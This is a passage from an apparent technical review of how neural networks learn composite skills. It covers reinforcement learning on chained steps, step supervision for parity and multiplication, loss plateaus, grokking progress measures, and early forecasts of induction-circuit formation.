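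The replacement task was a necessary control because a network can also learn unrelated skills one after another. In another experiment, the network learned two independent parities, one ten times rarer in the data than the other. It made rapid progress on the rare one only after it had finished learning the common one.

Liu and colleagues explain this as competition for the same weights. Optimizers such as Adam limit the size of each step, so a skill with large gradients largely determines its direction. If uᵢ is the share of skill i that is still unlearned and pᵢ is its frequency, their simplified model says that uᵢ falls at the rate

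η · pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

where η is an effective learning rate and N₀ represents progress lost to noise. If N₀ is zero, the rates for all the skills add up to η. Two skills then take twice as long as one, however rare the second is, which roughly matches the experiment. With plain gradient descent, independent skills don't compete in this way, but one that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

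Each unrelated subskill in a mixture can therefore delay the rest. One remedy is to give each skill its own part of the network. Liu and colleagues did this for a network that had to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of the examples. An ordinary network learned the two squares in sequence, while the divided network learned them in parallel and finished sooner. But if the network were completely divided, subskill examples could not train the component that a composite skill uses.

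### Subskills that stay separate

Language models that have learned each part of a task often fail to combine the parts, whereas in the product model the combination is automatic. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a test with chess positions, written either as a compact line of text or as a board drawn in characters. The full task was to turn the text into a board, reason about the board and turn the result back into text. A model with 8 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer 91.2% of the time after training on the full task. After training on the three steps separately, it was exactly right only 0.3% of the time, although 97.5% of its answers had the right format.

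Connecting the steps therefore seems to be another part of the skill, which the separate examples did not train. The second model saw no examples of the full task, so the test doesn't show how many it would have needed.

### When only the final answer earns a reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Suppose that only a correct final answer earns a reward and that each of k steps succeeds independently with probability p. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

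p^k

For p = 0.3 and k = 5, the success rate is about 0.0024, or one attempt in 400. Improving one step raises this rate only in proportion to the product of the other four steps' success probabilities, 0.0081, so the steps depend on one another as in the product model.

GRPO, a common RL method, compares several attempts at the same problem and gets no signal from the reward if all of them succeed or all of them fail. With eight attempts per problem, only about 2% of problems would produce at least one success. If earlier training on the subskills raised p to 0.9, the chain would succeed 59% of the time, and about 98% of problems would produce both successes and failures.

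This assumes that a model that can do each step will also chain them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this assumption with 25 functions on strings of characters, such as one that removes repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names, and the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each function's output without seeing its definition. They then compared two kinds of RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. For this further training they used one group of functions, and they tested the model on combinations of the others.

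| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of them. If it had chained them without further mistakes, it would have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It did worse than this, and more than half of its errors on triples came from ignoring the composition. RL on pairs eliminated these errors and raised accuracy on chains of four functions from about 1% to 15%. Most of the remaining errors were mistakes in single functions.

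Some of this ability carried over to another task, in which the model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a particular value. For problems with three numbers, RL on string functions raised accuracy from about 17% to 35% in a model that had also learned the basics of the number task, while a model that hadn't learned those basics failed completely.

These results may explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely improved performance on problems that combine them. Yuan and colleagues point out that such training doesn't reward composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

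### Does reinforcement learning create the composition?

Later work disagrees about how much RL adds. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used worked solutions to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic problems of two to five steps, then used RL on problems of six to nine steps. In some problems the model had to find the result from the starting value, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result.

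Models that had seen only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only backward reasoning at about 50%. Models that had seen both reached at least 95%, mainly because RL taught them which method to use for which problem. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, RL lengthened chains of reasoning but never produced a new method. The models had already learned to carry out several steps in a row, so the experiment doesn't test whether RL can teach a model to combine steps for the first time.

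Yuan's experiment doesn't fully test this either. Before RL, the model could already solve many of the pairs given enough attempts, so RL had correct solutions to reinforce. The results on longer chains are stronger evidence of new ability. On chains of five functions, the RL-trained model's advantage over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If RL had only made the original model's solutions more frequent, this gap should have narrowed with more attempts.

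Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models to write programs. A few supervised examples taught composition if they allowed no shortcut, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. RL preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. Yuan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about depth, perhaps because their tasks were different.

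How a model is trained before RL may also matter. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* finds, as Yuan and colleagues did, that RL builds reusable compositions where rejection fine-tuning produces many invalid shortcuts. But it also finds that practice with the basic operations isn't enough. The model's earlier training must also have organized those operations into procedures, which RL can then shorten.

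## Supervising the intermediate steps

When training rewards only the final answer, the signal for each step depends on how well the other steps work. Also labelling the intermediate results gives each step its own target within the same example. These labels can be text the model learns to write before its answer, quantities it must encode in its activations, or the outputs of another network that has partly learned the task.

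### Parity, two bits at a time

Suppose that the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the network must also predict the running parities along the way:

y₂ = x₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, y₄ = y₃x₄

If the network can read y₃ when it predicts y₄, it only has to find two relevant tokens, y₃ and x₄, instead of four bits. Every step is now a parity of two bits. Knowing one of the two still doesn't help predict the result, but there are few pairs to search.

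If 32 of 64 input bits determine the label, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of relevant bits. With running parities, the learner has to find 31 pairs instead. The first is one of 2,016 pairs of input bits, and the last is one of 4,371 pairs, because the learner can also choose among the 30 earlier results. The numbers of candidates at each step add up instead of multiplying, so the total for all 31 steps is less than 100,000.

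The network has to use the earlier results as well as predict them. Teacher forcing gives the network the correct earlier results during training, even when its own predictions of them are wrong. Each step then trains as if all the previous steps already worked, much as in clamping, and all the steps can train at once. At test time, the network has to rely on its own predictions.

### Hints and separate modules

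*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) reports an early experiment on a task that every standard learning method tested failed to learn. Each image contains three small shapes, and the network has to tell whether all three are the same or one is different. A network with a suitable structure learned the task when it was also trained to identify which shapes were present. Gülçehre and Bengio suggest that the task was hard because it is a composition of two highly nonlinear tasks.

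The hints weren't strictly necessary. Other architectures and optimizers already did much better than chance without them. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) later reached 100% accuracy with a generic model.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, make a different argument for dividing up a task. They compare a single network that drives a car with a system of separate modules, such as one that detects vehicles by camera and another by radar. Their proof is about how many examples engineers need to verify that the system rarely fails, not how fast gradient descent learns.

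Verifying a failure rate of ε for a single network takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a smaller sample may contain no failures. But if an accident requires three nearly independent failures, their probabilities multiply. If each has a probability of one in a million, all three occur together with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. Verifying this combined rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ examples. By the paper's bound, about 23 million examples without any of the three failures are enough to establish the individual rates with 99% confidence. This reduction depends on the assumption that the failures are nearly independent, which 23 million examples couldn't confirm.

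### Learning from labelled steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that step labels can make parity learnable. In their version, half of the d input bits are relevant. The network multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. With teacher forcing, a simple recurrent network learns this in a number of updates polynomial in d, whereas full gradient descent on the final answer alone needs exponentially many.

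The network loses little accuracy by relying on its own predictions at test time if each step is accurate enough. The error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates on correct inputs. With 256 input bits there are 127 steps, so if each is wrong in 0.01% of cases, the final answer is wrong in at most 1.3%.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model. When trained with step labels, the transformers learned the 32-bit task easily in a run of 100,000 updates, but without the labels they hadn't learned it after more than two million.

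The proof also extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function breaks down into a manageable number of logic gates, and labelling the output of every gate makes each step simple to learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyze a one-layer transformer that repeatedly processes its own output. They fixed the feedforward layer so that it turns the average of two bits into their product. The layer maps an average of 1 or −1, which means the bits agree, to 1, and an average of 0, which means they differ, to −1. The network therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step.

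Multiplying a step's label by the two correct bits gives 1 in every example. For a wrong pair, the product is 1 or −1 equally often, and its average over 100,000 examples is typically about 0.003 in size. Training starts with uniform attention, which dilutes the correct pair's signal to order 1/d², but it is still distinguishable from that of the wrong pairs. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, one large update is enough to learn all the steps.

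Without teacher forcing, errors in early steps spoil the inputs to later ones. Kim and Suzuki dealt with this by adding a filter that blocks later steps until the level below produces informative outputs. They proved that the network then learns one level of the tree per update, so a parity of k bits takes log₂k updates. They also ran more ordinary training with small learning rates, on 100,000 examples of 64 bits with 32 relevant:

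| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stuck at chance |
| Step labels, no teacher forcing | Loss on the steps fell, but the final answer stayed at chance |
| Step labels, teacher forcing | Learned the task |
| Step labels, filter instead of teacher forcing | Learned the task level by level |

Labels for every step were therefore not enough when the later steps had unreliable inputs.

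The proof is less conclusive about training without step labels. For datasets whose size is a power of d, it shows only that the number of updates must exceed a small power of d, and it assumes the gradients can contain worst-case errors. The exponential gap applies to exponentially large datasets.

### How many tokens an answer depends on

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure of when a transformer can start to learn a task. The globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that give some usable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the input. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

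I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

for some constant c. Here n is the length of the input, X[S] contains the tokens at the positions in S, P̂ contains the token counts and Y is the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the tokens and counts reduce the uncertainty about the answer.

The parity of k out of n bits has globality degree k if k is at most n/2. The parity of all n bits is an exception, because the number of −1s determines it.

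The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a graph with 2n points, which form either one loop of length 2n or two loops of length n. The network has to tell whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, because a short loop closes only when all n of its links are included. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

The loops in the cycle task also remove a shortcut, because every point has the same number of links. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates, but probably by using clues such as how many links each point had.

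Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on the cycle task, and the number of updates needed to learn it grew roughly exponentially with n. With 512 new examples per update, the smallest network failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates once n reached 7, which is a graph with only 14 points.

"How Far Can Transformers Reason?" conjectures that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays bounded as the input grows. The paper proves that a bounded degree is necessary in one case, a task variant with one or three loops, when the transformer is trained on the gradient averaged over all possible data. The globality degree describes only the start of learning, so it can't be used to predict how long a network takes to become accurate.

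### Scratchpads

A scratchpad is space where a model writes intermediate results before its answer. The difficulty of learning then depends on how many tokens each step uses, including earlier results. Writing down running parities reduces the globality degree of parity from k to 2. For the cycle task, the model can start at one of the two points and write down each point it reaches. If it returns to the start without meeting the other point, the two aren't connected. This scratchpad reduces the degree from at least n to 3, and transformers trained with it learned the task easily.

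A scratchpad helps because training labels the intermediate steps, not because it gives the model more space. For the variant with one or three loops, Abbe and colleagues proved that a scratchpad doesn't help if training never specifies what the model should write in it.

A model trained on correct steps can also learn a method that works only for familiar lengths. In another experiment, the graphs always had 24 points, but the model had to follow six links in training and twelve in the test. It learned the training task perfectly but failed the test. Abbe and colleagues solved this problem with an "inductive scratchpad", in which the model sees only the question and the latest state when it writes the next one. Training hides the earlier states and renumbers the positions, so the model learns one rule that it can apply repeatedly.

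The same method let a model trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle 50 to 55 bits. On addition problems, models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits handled 18 digits, and models trained on up to 4 digits handled 26 with a less natural number format. These extensions relied on specially designed inputs, such as numbers with random spaces between the digits.

### How much the labels must reveal

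Whoever writes the running parities has to know which bits are relevant, which is what the network was supposed to learn. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of labels could give the same exponential advantage as a label for every step.

With fewer labels, each step has more candidates to search. In the example with 32 relevant bits out of 64, a single label at the halfway point leaves two long parities, and the first has about 5 × 10¹⁴ candidates, still far too many to search. A label after every fourth relevant bit makes each step a parity of at most five tokens, with no more than 13 million candidates. Some steps can therefore go unlabeled, as long as the gaps between labels are not very long.

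Step labels can also reduce the number of examples that a learner with unlimited computing power needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers chains that apply the same unknown rule at every step. If every step is labeled, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the chain's length, provided the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension. This means there is a limit to how many inputs the rules can label in every combination. With only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to the chain's length. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* cites a result that this growth is unavoidable for some rules.

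Linear growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the resources needed to learn long parities, so in hard cases most of the benefit comes from making the search easier. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* also cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, even simple linear rules are computationally hard to learn from final answers when they are applied repeatedly.

Labelling the steps can even make a task harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that differ in their first step but always give the same answer after two steps. A learner therefore needs no examples to predict the answer, but may need arbitrarily many to learn the rule. The example is artificial, but real tasks may also have shortcuts that make some steps unnecessary.

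### Signals from a half-trained teacher

A partly trained network can provide useful training targets even if nobody has worked out the steps of the task. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". A fully trained teacher adds little on parity, because its outputs are practically the same as the labels. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues therefore also used checkpoints from earlier in the teacher's training (*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, 2024).

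The task was to compute the parity of six out of 100 bits. The teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and learned the task between about 9.7 and 10.8 million updates. In the middle of this transition, its outputs correlated much more strongly with the six relevant bits than with the others. A student with 100 neurons trained on these outputs for a million updates, then on the finished teacher's outputs, and reached 100% accuracy. Using a checkpoint from the start or end of the transition instead didn't work.

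The half-trained teacher's mistakes are informative because its outputs contain terms that depend on single bits, like the simple terms of a staircase function. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that the correlation between these outputs and each relevant bit can be of order 1/k. The student's relevant weights then stand out after on the order of k² examples, times a logarithmic factor, whereas finding the bits from the labels takes on the order of d^(k−1). For k = 6 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 36 examples compared with 10 billion. The proof assumes large batches, while the experiments used one example at a time.

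Someone still has to train the teacher, and this one needed about 10 million updates with 500 times as many neurons as the student. Progressive distillation therefore still requires a search, whose result the teacher passes on to the student.

The approach also helped when Panigrahi and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar. The best early checkpoint came from the middle of the rapid drop in the teacher's loss, when the teacher's predictions depended most on neighbouring words. On text from Wikipedia and books, a student that learned from successive checkpoints also became more accurate than one that learned only from the finished teacher.

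### Multiplication without written steps

A model that learns by writing out its steps may need to keep writing them at test time. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two ways of training a transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers directly.

Long multiplication suggests a suitable intermediate target. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits and so on, the running sum for digit k of the answer is

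ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of the running sum ĉₖ is the digit of the answer at that position, and the remaining digits are the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2·4 = 8, then 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, then 1·3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

In one method, a linear readout predicted each running sum from the activations of two attention heads, and its squared error counted towards the loss. In the other, the model first learned to write out the calculation, and training then removed eight tokens of it each epoch until only the answer remained. The researchers trained all the models from scratch on about 80,800 examples.

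| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only, 2 layers | About 1% |
| Answer only, 12 layers | About 1% |
| Answer and running sums, 2 layers | 99% |
| Written steps, gradually removed, 2 layers | 100% |

Without help, the two-layer model got about 81% of the individual digits right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. Even the lowest of these four depends on ten products of digits.

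The running sum probably helps because it rewards partial progress. A network that has found three of the four products in a sum can estimate the total better than one that has found none. But a network can't predict the last digit until it has found all four, as with parity.

In the model trained with written steps, the first layer gathered pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, and the second layer collected the information needed for each digit of the answer. The model trained on running sums developed a similar but not identical pattern.

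Bai and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone gets stuck in a local optimum. But they trained for at most 60 epochs, so a very long plateau would have looked the same. Training without supervision of the intermediate steps can also succeed. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% this way.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the format of the numbers. It arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, so that each step needs only nearby information, and reports that a model with 321 parameters is then enough to learn the task. This shows that the distance between digits in a line of text isn't essential to multiplication. But the grid also builds in part of the method, so the designer again has to know how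 to break down the problem.

Both methods from Bai and colleagues produce models that answer without writing any steps. The tests used new problems of the same size as the training problems, so they wouldn't show whether the models work only on four-digit numbers. That is a real possibility, because accuracy dropped on unfamiliar inputs in *Learning through Internalization*.

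## Detecting progress while the loss is flat

A flat loss curve looks the same whether the network is permanently stuck or about to learn the task. The transformers that failed to learn multiplication from answers alone could have been in either state. We can learn more from the height of the plateau and from measurements inside the network, but few of them let us predict when the loss will drop.

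### What the height of a plateau means

If a network has narrowed the answer to K options and gives each the same probability, its loss is log K. The plateau at log 2 in the image-labelling task is the case K = 2. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) uses a task in which K can vary. Each string of six characters has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is right. A network that uses the string but ignores the selector has a loss of log K.

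Small transformers reached this loss within a few hundred steps and stayed there for a while before their loss dropped to nearly zero. For K between 3 and 36, the plateau averaged 1.01 times log K.

The height of the plateau alone can be ambiguous because the loss is an average. A loss of log 2 could also mean that the network predicts half of the answers perfectly and assigns equal probability to four options for the rest. Sahasrabudhe therefore shuffled the selectors between examples, which should raise the loss if the network uses them. Shuffling did not change the loss on the plateau.

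The plateau's height also doesn't determine how long it lasts. With 10,000 training examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps regardless of K. As the number of examples D rose from 3,000 to 36,000, the plateau's length grew from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly as D^1.19.

The exponent is uncertain. A separate comparison of architectures gave 1.70 for transformers, 1.62 for gated MLPs and 1.47 for recurrent networks. Sahasrabudhe ran most conditions only once, and in the conditions with repeats, the standard deviation was between 22% and 71% of the mean. It is safer to conclude that the wait grows somewhat faster than the number of examples. A two-layer linear network reached the same plateau and was still there after 30,000 steps, so the height of the plateau doesn't show whether a network is learning slowly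 or will never learn the task.

One result contradicts the product model, in which a higher learning rate shortens the wait in proportion. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the network didn't learn the task. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to noise in the gradients keeping the network near the partial solution.

A task with more than one part can also produce a single plateau. In another version, one selector chose among five groups and a second chose among the four answers in a group. The loss stayed at log 20 and then fell almost to zero, with no plateau in between.

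### Could the plateau come from the metric?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argues that some abilities only seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. It attributes the apparent jump to nonlinear or discontinuous scores, such as those that count an answer only if every token is right. If so, scoring the same outputs differently would remove the jump.

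This doesn't explain every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, using the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

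The objection is weaker still for a plateau in the training loss, because the loss reflects even small changes in probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. Another score might show changes that cancel out in the average, but it can't show progress in outputs that stay evenly divided among the same K options.

The weights can change while the outputs stay almost the same, as in the product model. A measure of the parts then rises smoothly, even though no other way of scoring the outputs would show progress.

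An average loss can also hide sudden changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a language model's overall loss usually falls gradually even when its performance on individual tasks changes abruptly. Researchers may therefore see a plateau in one skill only if they measure the loss on examples that require that skill.

### Measures based on the finished solution

A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during a plateau and tracks the growth of the eventual solution. The Fourier gap is a progress measure for sparse parity that was suggested by theory. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead worked out how a trained network solved its task, then looked for signs of that solution earlier in training.

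The task was addition modulo 113, and the training data contained 30% of all pairs of numbers. A one-layer transformer soon answered all the training questions correctly, but reached nearly 100% on new ones only after about 10,000 epochs. The finished network represented each number as a set of angles, one for each of five key frequencies. It added the angles of the two inputs and compared the result with each possible answer c, using terms of the form

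cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is one of the frequencies. Every such term is largest when c is the right answer, so together the five make it stand out.

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures based on the network's key frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies, so it measures how well the general solution works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network can do by memorizing.

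Both measures changed continuously before accuracy on new questions jumped. The network first memorized the training data, then built the general solution, and finally lost the memorized one through weight decay. The jump came in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks that learned other group operations, with some overlap between them.

These measures explain a delay only in hindsight, because they depend on key frequencies taken from the finished network. They also describe grokking rather than a plateau in the training loss. The networks didn't grok without regularization such as weight decay, which supports the role of the last phase but doesn't show what would happen if the general solution formed sooner.

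### Attention patterns and repeated outputs

Gopalani and Hu measured several quantities during a plateau in the training loss. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each later number and the one before it, modulo 17. For an input that starts with 3, 5, 16, the output starts with 3, 8, 4. The network had a single attention head, with no softmax.

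Their attention measure is the share of all attention, ignoring signs, that goes to the positions needed for each output. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of the early increase came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

Two other signs of the plateau appeared almost immediately. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of the outputs were the same as the next one. The network's internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It appeared in the vectors after the attention layer, possibly because poorly trained attention adds nearly the same vector at every position. Both signs faded as attention improved.

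They then changed the attention during training:

- Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 from the start made learning faster and limited the similarity to about 0.6.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the plateau and the collapse.
- Fixing the embeddings and attention weights at their values from a finished run removed the plateau almost completely.
- Fixing the MLP or the embeddings at their final values, without the attention weights, hardly helped.

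These results are good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. They don't show that the repetition or the parallel vectors caused the delay, since Gopalani and Hu changed the attention and the other two changed in response.

The attention measure requires knowing in advance which positions the network should attend to. Repetition and similarity don't, so researchers can measure them on any task, but they are poor guides to how long the plateau will last. Networks that simply learned to copy a sequence also started with repetitive outputs, and their plateau was very brief.

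The same signs occur in language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to more than 0.9 within a few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. This pattern seems to be a general feature of early training, so it doesn't indicate when a particular composite skill will appear.

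### Early signs of an induction circuit

Some measures detect an induction circuit while it still has little effect. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. Earlier work on the same model had used its weights to compute a composition score, which measures how strongly the induction heads' keys depend on the previous-token heads' output.

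The composition score started to rise at around step 2,000 and rose faster from about step 8,500. The induction heads' attention pattern and the model's use of earlier context changed mostly between about step 8,500 and step 17,500. The connection between the heads was therefore growing well before the circuit had most of its effect.

Wang and colleagues used a different measure, called susceptibility. It considers small random changes to the weights, with changes that raise the overall loss much less likely. For a given head and a given next token, the susceptibility is

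−Cov(increase in overall loss when only the head changes, loss on the token − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance. If changes to the head that hurt the model overall hurt its prediction of this token even more, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head favours other tokens.

The researchers averaged the susceptibilities over tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat". The averages were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000. This timing is close to that of the composition score, although the two are calculated very differently.

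Calculating the composition score requires knowing which heads will form the circuit. Susceptibilities require only a class of tokens to examine, and can reveal structures nobody was looking for. When Wang and colleagues plotted tokens according to their susceptibilities, spaces that followed other spaces formed a separate group, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them. The model had apparently learned to count spaces, but the researchers don't know how.

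No one has shown that either measure predicts when the loss will drop. An early rise is easy to recognize once the whole curve is available, but the researchers didn't set a threshold in advance or test one on new runs. They also didn't change either quantity to see whether the circuit would form at a different time.

### Which training examples build the circuit

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested whether a sudden drop in loss needs a trigger, such as a batch of unusually helpful examples. It used influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change a chosen quantity. Here the quantity was the strength of an induction head in small Pythia models.

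The most influential 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence, and many of them were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or strings of meaningless characters. But these examples were spread evenly over the training steps, with no cluster just before the head formed. The researchers examined only a window around that time, so this doesn't show that they were equally common throughout training.

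The timing of the examples didn't matter much either. For steps 1,400 to 1,500, the researchers replaced the influential examples with ones from earlier or later in training, and every such replacement worked better than random examples. Removing influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of the heads, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strengths, so the changes mainly affected how fast the heads formed.

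This fits the product model, in which the drop comes when the parts are large enough, not when a special example arrives.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes the process as steady accumulation up to a critical number of training tokens, but one of its results doesn't fit a fixed number. The heads continued to develop when the researchers ignored the gradients of 95% of the examples. If this is like using a batch one-twentieth the size, a fixed number of tokens would require twenty times as many updates, but the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts only about three times as many. The number of updates therefore seems to matter as well as the amount of text.

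Researchers can use data attribution to change the waiting time, but they must first know which head to study and how to measure its strength. A smaller model can provide some of this information. Synthetic examples based on the data that influenced the 14-million-parameter model strengthened induction heads by 10% to 16% over the training interval in models with up to 160 million parameters.

### Forecasting the drop

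A useful forecast has to predict the time of the drop in advance and avoid false alarms in runs where the loss never drops. Aoyama's formula can predict before training starts when induction heads will form, but its prediction is the same for every run with the same batch size and sequence length.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the differences between such runs. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. The models learned to copy repeated text after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. He set an alarm to go off when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a low threshold.

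The alarms came in almost the same order as the networks learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the wait. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, gave the same correlation but only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the drop as it happened. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-token weight also grows well before the loss drops.

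Howe also trained networks that couldn't learn to copy, because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The alarm never went off for these networks. He then fixed the rule in advance and predicted a 300-step interval for each of 20 new runs, ten with a wider network and sparser repetition and ten with a different language. Nineteen of the predictions were right.

The rule gave false alarms when attention to the previous token was useful for something other than copying. Howe made a language in which the next token depended on the last two, and trained ten networks on a version without repetition. The alarm went off in all ten, although none could learn to copy. When the rule also required a small, simultaneous improvement in copying, the false alarms disappeared, and runs that did learn had a median warning of 1,900 steps.

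Attending to the previous token also helps a model predict ordinary text, so a previous-token head in a language model is weak evidence that an induction circuit is about to form. Previous-token heads did appear before copying in the public Pythia and OLMo models that Howe examined, which is consistent with his account.

The time between the alarm and the drop also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the drop, so Howe predicted that the drop would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, rather than a fixed number of steps after the alarm. This range covered all five runs in a further test with a new learning rate, but it is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans about steps 6,100 to 7,500, which is most of the range over which the original 30 networks learned to copy.

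These results come from a single author, who registered his predictions in his own public repository. They cover one skill in small networks, and the method needs a known precursor. Howe's alarm doesn't show that the precursor controls the timing. The clamping experiments are better evidence of that, because the rest of the circuit formed faster when the previous-token step was supplied.

Most other attempts at early warning concern grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found that a measure of the loss landscape rose before the jump in accuracy in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on the SCAN command task. It fits the length of the warning as

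0.149 · t^1.18

where t is the number of steps until grokking. For runs longer than about 39,000 steps, this formula puts the warning before the start of training, although the slowest runs took about 115,000 steps. It can't be a general law. In those slow runs, the signal appeared after only 2.6% of the wait, which is early but says little about when the jump will come.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a threshold that varied by less than 3% between random seeds. Setting the threshold for a new task requires a pilot run, which presumably has to grok. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a detector on five new runs that grokked and twelve that didn't, and reports both its warning times and its false alarms.

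Howe's own work on grokking shows why such tests matter. One measure, which didn't require labelled data, seemed to give warning 34,200 steps in advance. In a follow-up test it raised false alarms and turned out to respond mostly to changes he had made to the training method. A more complicated detector worked well on ordinary runs but gave no warning when he changed the training method, because it relied on features the change had disrupted.
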